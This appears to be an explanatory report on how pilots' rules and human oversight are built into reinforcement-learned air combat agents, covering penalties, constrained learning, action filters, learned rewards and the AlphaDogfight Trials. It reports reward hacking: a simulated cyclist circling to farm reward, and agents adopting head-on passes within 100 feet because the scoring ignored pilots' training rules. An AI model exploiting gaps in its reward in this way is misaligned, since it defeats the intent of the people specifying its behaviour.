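# Pilot-specified behaviour and human oversight in reinforcement-learned air combat agents

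## What air combat agents are and where pilots enter their design

An air combat agent is software that flies a combat aircraft, real or simulated, and chooses its manoeuvres. Air forces have long used simple agents that follow hand-written scripts as opponents in flight simulators. Newer agents learn to fight through reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, and a few have flown real fighter jets. Because these agents find their own tactics, they sometimes find ones that human pilots may not use. Pilots and engineers therefore try to build in pilot-specified behaviour, which is behaviour the agent shows because pilots asked for it through a reward, a limit, a written rule, a rating or a demonstration.

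### How an agent learns

Reinforcement learning runs as a loop. The agent receives an observation (data about its own aircraft and the others), takes an action (a movement of the controls, say) and gets back a reward, which is a number. Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, today usually a neural network. Over a very large number of simulated fights, a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make this quantity as large as possible:

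$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many fights, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent for simulated dogfights between two F-16s, part of a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA held in 2020. The agent observes the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, among other things, without sensor noise. It sets the throttle and the three main flight controls 50 times per simulated second. It does damage while the opponent is inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. The damage per second is (3,000 − d)/2,500, where d is the distance in feet, so it falls from 1 at the near edge of the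 cone to zero at the far edge. An aircraft loses when its health runs out or when it drops below 1,000 feet, and a fight still undecided after five minutes is a draw.

An untrained agent that moves its controls at random will almost never hold its nose on the opponent at close range, so it almost never scores and has little to learn from. Discounting makes this worse by reducing the value of later rewards. At the setting Pope and colleagues used, 0.99 per step, a reward one second away counts for about 60% of an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds away for less than 1%. Designers address this with reward shaping, which means adding terms that encourage or discourage particular behaviour. Pope and colleagues' agent, for example, earned reward for getting behind its opponent and was penalised for sinking towards the 1,000-foot floor. A penalty discourages an action but leaves it available,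 whereas a hard limit removes it from the agent's choices.

The same agent is hierarchical. Ten times a second, a top-level policy picks which of three specialised policies will fly the aircraft. Each of the three had already learned to stay above the altitude floor, but the designers also penalised the top-level policy for low flying because certain sequences of switches could still take the aircraft too low.

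An agent's behaviour also depends on the opponents it trains against. In self-play, these are copies or earlier versions of the agent, so the opposition improves as the agent does. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) uses self-play as the third of four training stages. The agents first trained against aircraft flying to random points, then against aircraft that pursued them, then against themselves, and finally against a mixture of the policies from the third stage. No pilot takes part in self-play, and nothing in it favours tactics that a pilot would recognise.

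Agents can also learn tactics nobody requested when the reward omits something. For two of the F-16 agent's three specialised policies, the positional term in the reward depended only on pointing the nose at the opponent, with no extra credit for being behind it. Pope and colleagues report that both policies learned to attack from all sides, including head-on.

### Within and beyond visual range

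Dogfighting is combat within visual range, where pilots can see each other and fight with cannon and short-range missiles. Beyond visual range, they rely on radar and other sensors and fire medium- or long-range missiles. The boundary is approximate. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) puts it at roughly 12 km on a clear day, depending on aircraft size, while US Air Force training rules set it at 5 nautical miles, about 9 km.

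Most real engagements now take place beyond visual range, according to *Calculated Moves* (Toubman, 2020), a doctoral thesis on generating simulated opponents for pilot training. But fewer than half of the studies that Gorton and colleagues reviewed dealt with combat at that range. The reviewers suspect that dogfights are popular partly because their goals are easy to express as a reward. Long-range combat involves less acrobatics and more strategy, such as deciding when to use the radar, when to fire, and how to make an incoming missile waste its energy. Orders about whom a pilot may shoot at also matter more, because the pilot cannot identify the target by sight.

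### Four things called "rules"

Papers on air combat agents use the word "rule" for at least four things. Safety limits protect the aircraft, and training rules keep people alive in practice combat. Doctrine is an air force's agreed principles and standard tactics for fighting. Rules of engagement are orders stating when and against whom force may be used. In the United States, the four divide roughly as follows.

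| Kind of rule | Example | Who sets it | Who may waive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft safety limit | The F-16's limit of nine times the force of gravity | The engineering authority for the aircraft type, through the flight manual | The same authority, for instance for a test flight |
| Training rule | At least 500 feet between aircraft in practice combat | The air force, through the command responsible for fighter training | A major command, well above the pilot's own squadron |
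| Doctrine | Fighters fly and fight in pairs | The service's leadership, through doctrine and tactics publications | No formal waiver: commanders and flight leads depart from it on their own judgement |
| Rules of engagement | Identify an aircraft as hostile by approved means before firing at it | Political leaders and senior commanders | The authority that issued the order, or a commander to whom it has delegated the power |

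Training rules are the easiest of the four to inspect, because the air force publishes them. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022) sets the 500-foot separation and doubles it at night, in bad weather and for some student training. It also sets a floor of 5,000 feet above the ground for unrestricted manoeuvring. Pilots may fight lower, but only under tighter limits on how they turn and dive. A request to waive the 5,000-foot floor goes up the chain of command to the director of operations at Air Combat Command, which wrote the manual. Every approved waiver must have an expiry date, and exercise directors must brief all participants on the waiver beforehand.

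The simulated dogfight had a floor of 1,000 feet, a fifth of the training floor. In practice combat, U.S. Air Force pilots must also break off a gun attack from the target's front quarter once they are within 9,000 feet of it. The scoring cone in the simulation ended at 3,000 feet, so every head-on shot that earned points there would have broken the rule. Such shots endanger nobody in a simulator, but on a training range two aircraft closing nose to nose have very little time to avoid a collision.

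The U.S. Air Force requires pilots to comply with the manual, but also leaves room for "sound aircrew judgement" in situations that the text does not clearly define. An agent relies on its policy, so where the reward and the limits don't specify what to do, it follows whatever behaviour scored best in training.

### Where a person can enter

People can influence an agent at three points: when they design it, while it trains, and when it operates.

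Designers choose an agent's rewards and limits, and how much it will decide. Pope and colleagues wrote the reward for one of their policies using fighter pilots' knowledge of the "control zone", a region behind an opponent from which that opponent cannot shake off the attacker. *BVR Sim* (2026), an open simulator for combat beyond visual range, offers designers reward terms that include altitude safety, survival and a penalty for launching duplicate missiles. Each term has a weight, so a designer can remove altitude safety from an agent's reward by setting its weight to zero.

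The reward weights also determine how heavily losing an aircraft counts against destroying one. In their 2025 dogfighting study, Selmonaj and colleagues took 5 points from the attack policy for crashing or being shot down and gave it between 1 and 10 points for destroying an opponent, with the most for a kill from behind. An agent could therefore lose its own aircraft and still gain points overall if it made a well-placed kill. For the policy that chooses between attacking, engaging and defending, they capped the kill reward at 5 points, so the same trade at best breaks even. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) instead gives 1,000 points for victory and takes 1,000 for defeat, with smaller terms for good position and for avoiding missiles. In an air force, a commander would normally decide how many aircraft a victory is worth, but in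 these papers that judgement is an engineering setting.

Designers can also confine learning to a small part of the agent. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) starts from a behaviour tree, a readable, hand-written structure that selects which behaviour is active at each moment. The researchers replaced only the part that handles engagements with a learned policy and left collision avoidance, reactions to threats, formation flight and the return to base unchanged.

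During training, people can rate an agent's behaviour, demonstrate what it should do, or review its fights so that the designers can revise it. A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched a few playbacks of the F-16 agent's policies, and Pope and colleagues reshaped the rewards until the behaviour looked right. In imitation learning, the agent learns from demonstrations by copying recorded expert behaviour. This suits air combat because, as Gorton and colleagues observe, experts may have views on exactly how to perform a task, and showing it can be easier than writing a reward for it. The weakness of imitation learning is drift, in which a small error takes the agent into a situation that the recordings do not cover, where its next error is likely to be larger. Some methods therefore ask the expert what to do in the new situation.

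In operation, a person can command the agent, supervise it or intervene. Nobody has time to approve each movement when an agent moves its controls 50 times a second, so human authority in flight has to apply to slower decisions, such as which task to carry out or whether to fire. In the newest American tests, a safety pilot sits in the cockpit of an AI-controlled F-16, monitors the agent and can use a switch to move between human and AI control (DARPA, 2026). DARPA calls this arrangement "human-on-the-loop", meaning that the system acts by itself while someone watches and can step in.

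The phrase "human in the loop" has two meanings. In debates about weapons, it means a person whose input the system needs before it acts. In machine learning, it often means a person whose judgements shape what the system learns. Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) use it in both senses in *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, where they describe people who influence and evaluate agents "during training and execution". Their system lets people fly with or against learned agents in a simulator, and they plan to collect feedback from real pilots to improve the agents. A system can involve people in one of these ways without the other. Pilots might rate thousands of an agent's fights during training, and the finished agent could still fire without human input.

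### From written rules to real jets

Research on autonomous air combat goes back to the 1950s, and for most of that time people wrote the behaviour by hand. Toubman describes the usual process for simulator opponents: a training specialist specifies the behaviour, a subject matter expert refines it, a programmer turns it into code, and the three then check the result together. This process is slow and often produces predictable opponents, but it has the advantage that a person deliberately chose every rule in the program. Learning methods offered the prospect of faster development and more varied opponents. When Gorton and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024, they sorted it into 24 groups of studies, three-quarters of which used neural networks. Most aimed to improve simulator training for pilots, though by then a learned agent had also beaten an expert human pilot in DARPA's AlphaDogfight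 Trials, and others had flown the X-62A, a modified F-16 test aircraft.

AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, and combat beyond visual range is the next step. In July 2026 DARPA announced flights of an agent on a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, one of several such aircraft. In August, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reported 27 autonomous intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights. In November, *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* (Singsit, 2026) reported that the Swedish manufacturer had flown its own agent on a Gripen E fighter in scenarios beyond visual range. Saab had earlier flown an agent from the German company Helsing. Saab expects the technology to advise pilots on tactics or to fly uncrewed aircraft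 alongside crewed ones, according to *Saab har låtit egna AI-agenter flyga Gripen* (Sällström, 2026).

These uses place different demands on an agent. One that helps an air force look for new tactics is most useful with few restrictions, whereas one that plays an enemy in pilot training has to fight as that enemy would. There is no agreed standard for how an agent should fight, since, as Toubman notes, "good air combat behaviour" remains ill-defined. Winning is easier to measure, but whether it can excuse breaking a rule depends on which of the four kinds of rule is broken. A tactic that breaks the aircraft is worth little even if it wins. A breach of doctrine may mean that the agent has found something better, but a breach of the rules of engagement is disobedience however the fight ends. Training rules fall somewhere between, since they exist for practice and matter most when there are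 people in the other aircraft. This leaves open what an agent's makers should have it do if it wins more by ignoring what pilots are taught, and who decides.

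## Theory: ways to build a rule into a learned policy, and what a rule costs

Designers can build a pilot's rule into a learned policy in five ways. They can penalise the agent for breaking the rule, limit how often it may break the rule on average, remove the forbidden actions, place the policy inside a hand-written structure, or derive the reward from people's judgements. These methods differ considerably in what they guarantee, and the strongest guarantees apply only to rules about the agent's own commands.

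### A penalty in the reward

The simplest route subtracts a number from the reward whenever the agent breaks the rule. An invented example shows the effect. Suppose that training can produce either of two policies. Policy A wins 90% of its fights and breaks a minimum-distance rule in 40% of them. Policy B wins 75% and breaks the rule in 5%. Count a win as one point and charge $p$ points for each fight with a violation. The average scores are then

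$$\text{A: } 0.90 - 0.40\,p \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.75 - 0.05\,p$$

B scores higher when $0.35\,p$ exceeds 0.15, that is, when $p$ is above about 0.43 of a win. Below that value training favours A, and the agent keeps breaking the rule in 40% of its fights because the extra wins outweigh the penalty. Raising $p$ from 0.42 to 0.44 cuts the violation rate from 40% to 5%. No value of $p$ favours a rate in between, although A and B tie at the threshold itself.

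A third policy, C, wins 80% of fights and breaks the rule in 20%. If an air force would accept violations in up to 20% of practice fights, C is the best of the three, but no penalty selects it. At the threshold penalty, A and B both score about 0.73 and C scores 0.71. At any other penalty, either A or B beats C by a wider margin. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show that this is a general problem in deep learning. A penalty sets how much performance is worth giving up to reduce violations, but it does not directly set the violation rate. Designers therefore search for a suitable penalty by trial and error, with a full training run for each attempt. In one case that Ramirez and colleagues reproduce, which required removing half of a neural network's parameters, the search took seven runs.

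Ramirez and colleagues also object to penalties on grounds of accountability. Anyone can check whether a policy meets a limit such as "at most 5%", and loosening that limit is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty also loosens the rule, but it can look like routine tuning. They do accept penalties for soft preferences. By that standard, penalties suit doctrine better than rules of engagement, because commanders may depart from doctrine on their own judgement.

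Penalties have firmer support when the agent must never break the rule. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that some finite penalty is then large enough to enforce the rule, and that a larger one does no harm to the best policy. The proof assumes that an action always has the same result in the same state, which is doubtful when an opponent is also manoeuvring. It also assumes that once failure becomes unavoidable, it happens within a bounded time $T$.

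That delay matters because an aircraft in a steep enough dive can no longer pull out in time, even while it is still above the altitude floor. The penalty has to outweigh the benefits of diving while the agent can still recover, when the failure is in the future and its penalty is discounted. The penalty that the proof requires therefore grows roughly as $1/\gamma^{T}$. At the AlphaDogfight agent's discount of 0.99 per step, with 50 steps per second, a failure two seconds away needs a penalty about 2.7 times as large as an immediate one, and a failure ten seconds away needs one about 150 times as large.

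*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) derives how large the penalty for unsafe states must be when outcomes are partly random. In its simplest example, the agent loses one point per step, and an unsafe state lies nearer than the goal. If the agent also loses one point for entering the unsafe state, the best policy goes straight there, because that ends the task sooner. The best policy goes to the goal only when the penalty exceeds two points. In general, the derived penalty rises with the time the task can take and falls with the agent's control over the outcome. This penalty guarantees the lowest achievable probability of an unsafe ending, which may be well above zero. A much larger penalty gives the same final behaviour but slows learning.

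Penalties have worked well in practice. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark of simulated robots on which penalty methods outperformed an algorithm designed for constraints, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues report a similar result for their own method. The main weakness of an agent with a well-chosen penalty is therefore that nobody has stated what violation rate it should reach.

### Shaping that cannot change the best policy

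A penalty for breaking a rule is meant to change which policy is best, but reward shaping that is meant only to speed up learning can change it by accident. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe a case from 1998 in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal and forgot to penalise riding away. The agent rode in circles near the start, collecting the reward on each lap.

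Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the following term to the reward when the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Whatever potential the designer chooses, the best policy for the shaped reward is also the best for the original reward. Adding up the discounted shaping rewards over a fight of $T$ steps shows why, since nearly all the terms cancel:

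$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. That term depends only on where the fight began, so it changes every policy's total by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. With this kind of shaping, the cyclist would have lost on one half of each circle what it gained on the other half. Ng and colleagues also proved that shaping of any other form may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the task.

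Such shaping can still make learning much faster. Many learning algorithms keep an estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that an agent with potential-based shaping updates these estimates exactly as an unshaped agent would if its starting estimates had $\Phi(s)$ added to them. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess, and a bad one can slow learning. If the starting estimates are too low, the time to find a distant goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

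Potential-based shaping therefore cannot impose a rule that the best policy would break. Suppose a designer wants the aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart, and gives states a higher potential the further apart they are. An agent that closes to within 500 feet loses potential on the way in and, on balance, recovers it on the way out. If the winning tactic involves passing at 300 feet, it remains the winning tactic. To impose the rule, the designer needs a reward term that changes how policies rank, such as a penalty for every moment spent inside the limit. The altitude penalty that Pope and colleagues used is of this kind, because it applies at every step the agent flies too low.

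In self-play the best policy depends on what the opponent does, so the theorem needs a counterpart for games. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* explains that this shaping leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged. These are combinations of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. But the shaping affects how the agents explore, so it may influence which equilibrium they reach when a game has several.

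### A limit on the expected number of violations

Instead of pricing violations, designers can state how many they will accept. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process. It keeps the usual loop of observation, action and reward, and adds a cost, such as 1 for every violation. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward $J_R$ whose expected cost $J_C$ stays within a budget $d$:

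$$\max_{\pi \,:\, J_C(\pi) \le d} \; J_R(\pi)$$

The usual way to solve this brings back a penalty but lets the training process set it. The algorithm maximises

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

where $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of a violation. After each batch of fights the algorithm raises $\lambda$ if the agent exceeded its budget and lowers it if the agent stayed below.

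In the invented example with a budget of 20%, the multiplier climbs while the agent flies policy A. When it passes 0.43, policy B becomes the better choice, violations drop to 5%, and the multiplier starts to fall again. The best solution is to fly A in 43% of fights and B in the rest. That gives violations in 20% of fights and wins in 81%, slightly more than policy C. Massiani and colleagues point out that the best policies under such a budget are often random mixtures like this. Pilots may find this an odd way to follow a rule, since the agent in effect tosses a weighted coin before each fight to decide whether to fly the policy that keeps its distance.

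*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that, for a broad class of policies, the multiplier version of the problem has the same optimal value as the original. But the right multiplier does not by itself identify the right policy. With a multiplier of 0.43, A, B and every mixture of them score the same, including mixtures that exceed the budget.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions. No fixed weighting of the rewards can ensure that it learns to do so. The paper's solution is to keep adjusting the multiplier while the agent operates, with a policy trained to respond to it. Under some standard assumptions, the agent then meets its requirements in the long run with probability one, and its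 reward comes close to the best possible. The guarantee holds only while the adjustment continues. If the designers stop it and install the current policy, that policy might be A or B.

The multiplier can also cause problems during training. It reacts to violations that have already happened, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting cycle. Penalties are first too weak and then overshoot, so the policy alternates between violations and excessive caution. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that these methods do not rule out violations while the multiplier is adapting. Those violations hurt nobody in a simulator, but they would matter for an agent that kept learning in a real aircraft.

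Even when an agent keeps within its budget, its violations can be spread across fights in different ways. An average of 0.1 violations per fight could be one violation in every tenth fight, or ten violations in every hundredth. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses a requirement closer to how people usually think about safety, that the agent should stay within safe conditions for an entire run with at least a stated probability. A strict enough budget guarantees this, since the share of fights with a violation can never exceed the average number of violations per fight. An even stricter requirement is that the agent keep its accumulated cost under a threshold with probability one. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this as a separate problem.

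### One limit, four results

An average can also hide where the violations occur. Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, show how much this matters with a small example from the planning of air strikes. A planner faces two equally likely situations, A and B, and will accept violations in at most 5% of decisions. Three options exist in both:

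- A risky plan earns an average reward of 1.0 and breaks a limit 60% of the time.
- A cautious plan earns 0.8. It never breaks a limit in situation A and does so 10% of the time in situation B.
- Deferring the decision earns 0.3 and breaks nothing.

| How the 5% limit applies | Choice in A | Choice in B | Mean reward | Highest violation rate in either situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Risky | Risky | 1.00 | 60% |
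| To the average over both situations | Cautious | Cautious | 0.80 | 10% |
| To the plan chosen in each situation | Cautious | Defer | 0.55 | 0% |
| To each situation, when the planner cannot certify the cautious plan | Defer | Defer | 0.30 | 0% |

The policy meets the limit exactly if the limit applies to the average, because 0% in one situation and 10% in the other average to 5%. But all the violations happen in situation B, at twice the accepted rate. An air combat agent could also meet an average limit on close passes by keeping its distance in good weather and passing too close at night, when the U.S. Air Force doubles the required separation.

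Applying the limit to each situation removes this loophole but lowers the reward by another 0.25. Part of that loss comes from requiring a single plan. If the planner could choose between the cautious plan and deferral at random with equal probability in situation B, the violation rate there would be 5% and the mean reward 0.675.

The last row arises because a learner has to estimate violation rates from trials. If a plan's true violation rate is 5%, the chance that $n$ independent trials all pass without a violation is $0.95^n$. This is 5.1% for 58 trials and 4.8% for 59. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 5% therefore takes at least 59 trials, all without a violation. A single violation raises the requirement to 93 trials. With no violations, lowering the limit to 1% raises it to 299. The test also rejects many plans that meet the 5% limit. A plan with a true rate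 of 3% has only about a one-in-six chance of completing 59 trials without a violation.

A learner that is penalised or blocked whenever it approaches a risky option may never collect trials of that option. It then defers everywhere and has a perfect safety record. Bagci and colleagues note that the violation record alone cannot distinguish such a learner from one for which no acceptable plan exists. A low violation rate therefore means little without knowing how often the agent attempted the task.

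### A hard limit on the available actions

A hard limit adds a check between the policy and the aircraft. If the agent chooses from a list of actions, a mask sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero. If it moves continuous controls, a filter replaces a forbidden command with the nearest permitted one.

For rules about the agent's own commands, this is as strong a guarantee as software can offer. A mask can block the firing command until a person releases it, whatever the policy has learned. Many other rules concern outcomes. Whether two aircraft stay 500 feet apart depends on both of them, so the check has to predict what will happen. It also has to act well before they reach that distance, because two aircraft flying nose to nose at 500 knots each close the last 500 feet in about 0.3 seconds.

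Control barrier functions are a standard way to make a filter act in time. The designer defines a safety margin $h$, which is positive while the aircraft is safe, and the filter permits only actions that satisfy

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $h$ is the height above an altitude floor and $\eta$ is 0.1, an aircraft 1,000 feet above the floor may lose at most 100 feet in the next step, and an aircraft 100 feet above it at most 10. The closer the aircraft is to the floor, the more gently it has to descend. For a real aircraft the margin would also have to include the rate of descent, because no control can stop a dive instantly.

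The guarantee depends on how accurately the filter models the aircraft. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that with a wrong model the corrected action may still be unsafe, and that sometimes no available action satisfies the condition. Designers can easily overlook the need to decide what the filter does in that case. In one of the book's code examples, the filter lets the policy's original action through if it finds no safe replacement.

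The filter's effect also depends on whether the designers attach it before or after training. A policy trained without the filter may never learn to avoid the forbidden actions, in which case the filter has to intervene constantly, but a policy trained with it may come to rely on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends that the agent learn from the action the aircraft carried out, since it would otherwise credit the results to an action that never took place. It also lists the intervention rate among the things to measure, which would show how much of an agent's good behaviour comes from the filter.

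When designers cannot compute in advance which actions break a rule, they can train a second model to predict it. Bagci and colleagues do this for strike plans. They mask routes that cross closed airspace, since they can check this beforehand. They cannot calculate whether all the aircraft will return, so a learned model estimates the risk, and the planner may choose only plans that the model rates as safe enough. This layer is called "hard", but it still allows violations because the risk model can be wrong and the risk limit is 5%, not zero.

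### A written structure around a learned part

Designers can also write most of the agent by hand and use a learned policy for only one part, as in the behaviour tree whose engagement branch was the only learned component. While a hand-written branch is active, the aircraft follows that branch's rules, and a pilot can read the conditions that activate it. If the tree always puts evading a missile ahead of attacking, training will not change that order.

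This guarantee covers when the learned policy flies the aircraft but not how it flies, so any rule that applies during an engagement still needs a penalty, a budget or a hard limit. The handover can also fail, because the learned policy can bring the aircraft into a state from which the hand-written collision avoidance cannot recover it, particularly if the policy was trained without it.

A structure made of several learned policies offers less, because the switching is also learned. Pope and colleagues trained the three specialised policies of their dogfighting agent separately and froze them before training the policy that chooses among them. Like a finished piece of written software, a frozen policy does not change while another part learns, so what testers know about it remains true. But it may meet situations that the tests did not cover, because a different policy now decides when it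 takes over. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats it as an unsolved question which level should enforce a safety limit.

### A reward learned from people

When pilots can recognise good flying but cannot define it, designers can train a model to infer a reward from the pilots' ratings, comparisons or recorded flights. The agent then learns from that reward as it would from any other.

The inferred reward should agree with the pilots' judgements on the kinds of flight they have judged, but it may not agree with them at all on other kinds. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several different rewards often fit the same data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. Some differences between these rewards are harmless. For example, two rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping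 lead to the same best policy.

Some differences between rewards that fit the same recordings could matter a great deal. Suppose that in thousands of recorded flights no pilot ever came within 500 feet of another aircraft. The recordings would fit a reward with a strict rule about distance, but they would fit equally well a reward without one if coming close had never been useful. An agent trained on either reward would fly like the pilots in familiar situations. In a new situation where a close pass wins the fight, only the agent trained with the rule would keep its distance. More recordings of the same kind would not show which reward is right. To find out, designers would have to ask pilots to judge close passes, or ask them for the rule.

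A learned reward is therefore a poor way to encode a rule that pilots can already state. It is more useful for qualities that manuals don't quantify, such as smoothness, timing and sensible caution.

### What a restriction costs, and when it can pay

However designers impose a rule, it cannot raise the best score that the agent could achieve in the task it trains on. Let $\Pi$ be the set of all policies the agent could learn, $\Pi_R$ the set of those that keep the rule, and $J$ the score. Every policy in $\Pi_R$ is also in $\Pi$, so

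$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_R} J(\pi) \;\le\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi)$$

If keeping the rule wins more fights, an unrestricted agent can learn to keep it anyway. The rule makes a difference only when breaking it would win more fights, and keeping it then reduces wins. In the invented example, cutting violations from 40% to 5% means winning 15 fewer fights in every hundred. The same reasoning covers penalties, because the best policy under a penalised reward cannot win more fights than the best policy without the penalty.

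Agents with and without a rule have to be compared against the same opponents. If an agent with a distance rule trains against copies of itself, those copies follow the rule too, so its win rate in training is a poor measure of how much the rule reduces its performance. The effect becomes visible when the agent meets an opponent without the rule.

The points above concern the best possible score in the training task, but air forces care about other things. A rule can improve real results in three kinds of cases.

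An inaccurate simulator is the most obvious. A policy that scores well in simulation may depend on something that is false in the air, such as perfect knowledge of the opponent's position. A rule that keeps the agent out of conditions where the simulator is unreliable lowers its simulated score and may raise its real one. Some learning methods build this in. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a penalised reward for agents that train on a learned model of the world,

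$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $u$ measures how uncertain the model is about action $a$ in state $s$. Designers often estimate it by training several models and checking how far they disagree. Pilots' rules can serve a similar purpose if they reflect accidents that the simulator does not reproduce.

A score can also omit something important. In the strike-planning problem of Bagci and colleagues, the reward does not include the minimum fuel reserve or the closed airspace, so an agent that only maximises reward learns about them, if at all, through their side effects. We can use the invented example to estimate roughly when a rule is worthwhile. Suppose that a collision is as bad as losing five wins and that the score does not count collisions. The distance rule is then worthwhile if more than about 9% of violations end in a collision, since 9% of five wins is 0.45, slightly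 more than the threshold of 0.43.

The remaining case is limited training, where the policy an agent finds may be far from the best possible. Pope and colleagues needed up to a month of computing for each of their specialised policies. A rule that excludes poor options shortens the search considerably. If it removes half of the available actions at each of ten successive decisions, about a thousandth of the possible sequences remain. A rule can also hinder learning, as with the learner that defers everywhere because its restrictions keep it from gathering evidence.

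If an agent with rules outscores one without them in the simulator where both trained, by the same measure and against the same opponents, then the agent without rules had not found its best policy, and longer training might reverse the result. Even an agent that had found its best policy in training could do worse than one with rules in a different simulator, under a more complete score or in real flight.

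## Competition evidence: the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020

In theory, a rule reduces an agent's wins only if breaking it would help the agent win. The AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated dogfighting contest that ended in August 2020, gave a public example of such a rule. The winning agent flew straight at its opponents and sometimes passed them at a fifth of the minimum distance that pilots must keep in practice combat. It then beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0. The runner-up had learned partly from fighter pilots' ideas about how to position an aircraft in a dogfight, and its developers published enough detail to show what happened to those ideas during training.

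### Eight teams and a simulated gun

DARPA held the trials to prepare for Air Combat Evolution, a larger programme to automate dogfighting and build pilots' trust in the software. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and ran the events. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) gives the laboratory's account. The organisers wanted to know whether anyone could teach an AI program to dogfight, whether a contest would attract companies from outside the usual defence industry, and whether the format would speed up development. They did not set out to learn whether agents could fight within pilots' rules.

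The teams were Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), they ranged from major defence contractors to a firm of four people and had less than a year to prepare. In November 2019 and January 2020 their agents fought opponents supplied by APL. Over the whole programme, APL's opponents included "Zombie", which flew straight and level; a scripted opponent that recognised the state of the fight and picked a prepared response; and an agent that had learned by self-play without human input. The teams' agents first fought each other in a scrimmage in May 2020. In the final, held from 18 to 20 August, they fought APL's agents on the first day and each other in a round robin on the second, and the best four competed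 in a knockout on the third.

Every agent flew the same simulated F-16, armed only with a gun. The simulator did not model bullets, and an aircraft took damage for as long as it was inside a two-degree-wide scoring cone ahead of its opponent's nose. An agent could therefore score by pointing straight at its target, whereas a real pilot has to aim ahead of a moving aircraft. The simulator reported each aircraft's remaining fuel but did not count ammunition. It also gave every agent perfect information about its opponent, even when the opponent was directly behind it.

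The scoring included only one of the pilots' usual training rules, a minimum altitude, and set it much lower than in training. An aircraft that dropped below this floor lost the fight, yet the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) reported that one of the four finalists crashed three times on the last day.

Agents in the trials could ignore the other training rules without affecting their score. They lost nothing by coming within 500 feet of an opponent or by attacking with the gun from in front. The U.S. Air Force also tells pilots who meet head-on to pass on the right where they can, and tells an attacker who loses sight of the other aircraft to turn away from its last known position. A U.S. Navy training brief bans gun attacks from head-on or from the side, and requires pilots to break off other gun attacks at 1,000 feet so that they pass no closer than 500 feet.

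### Heron's head-on attacks

Heron Systems, a small company from Maryland, won the contest. At the start of each fight its agent turned towards the opponent, flew directly at it while firing, and veered away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the agent sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. Against other agents it scored 213 kills and lost 16 times, winning 93% of the fights that ended in a kill. In the knockout it beat Aurora 17–2 and Lockheed Martin 16–4.

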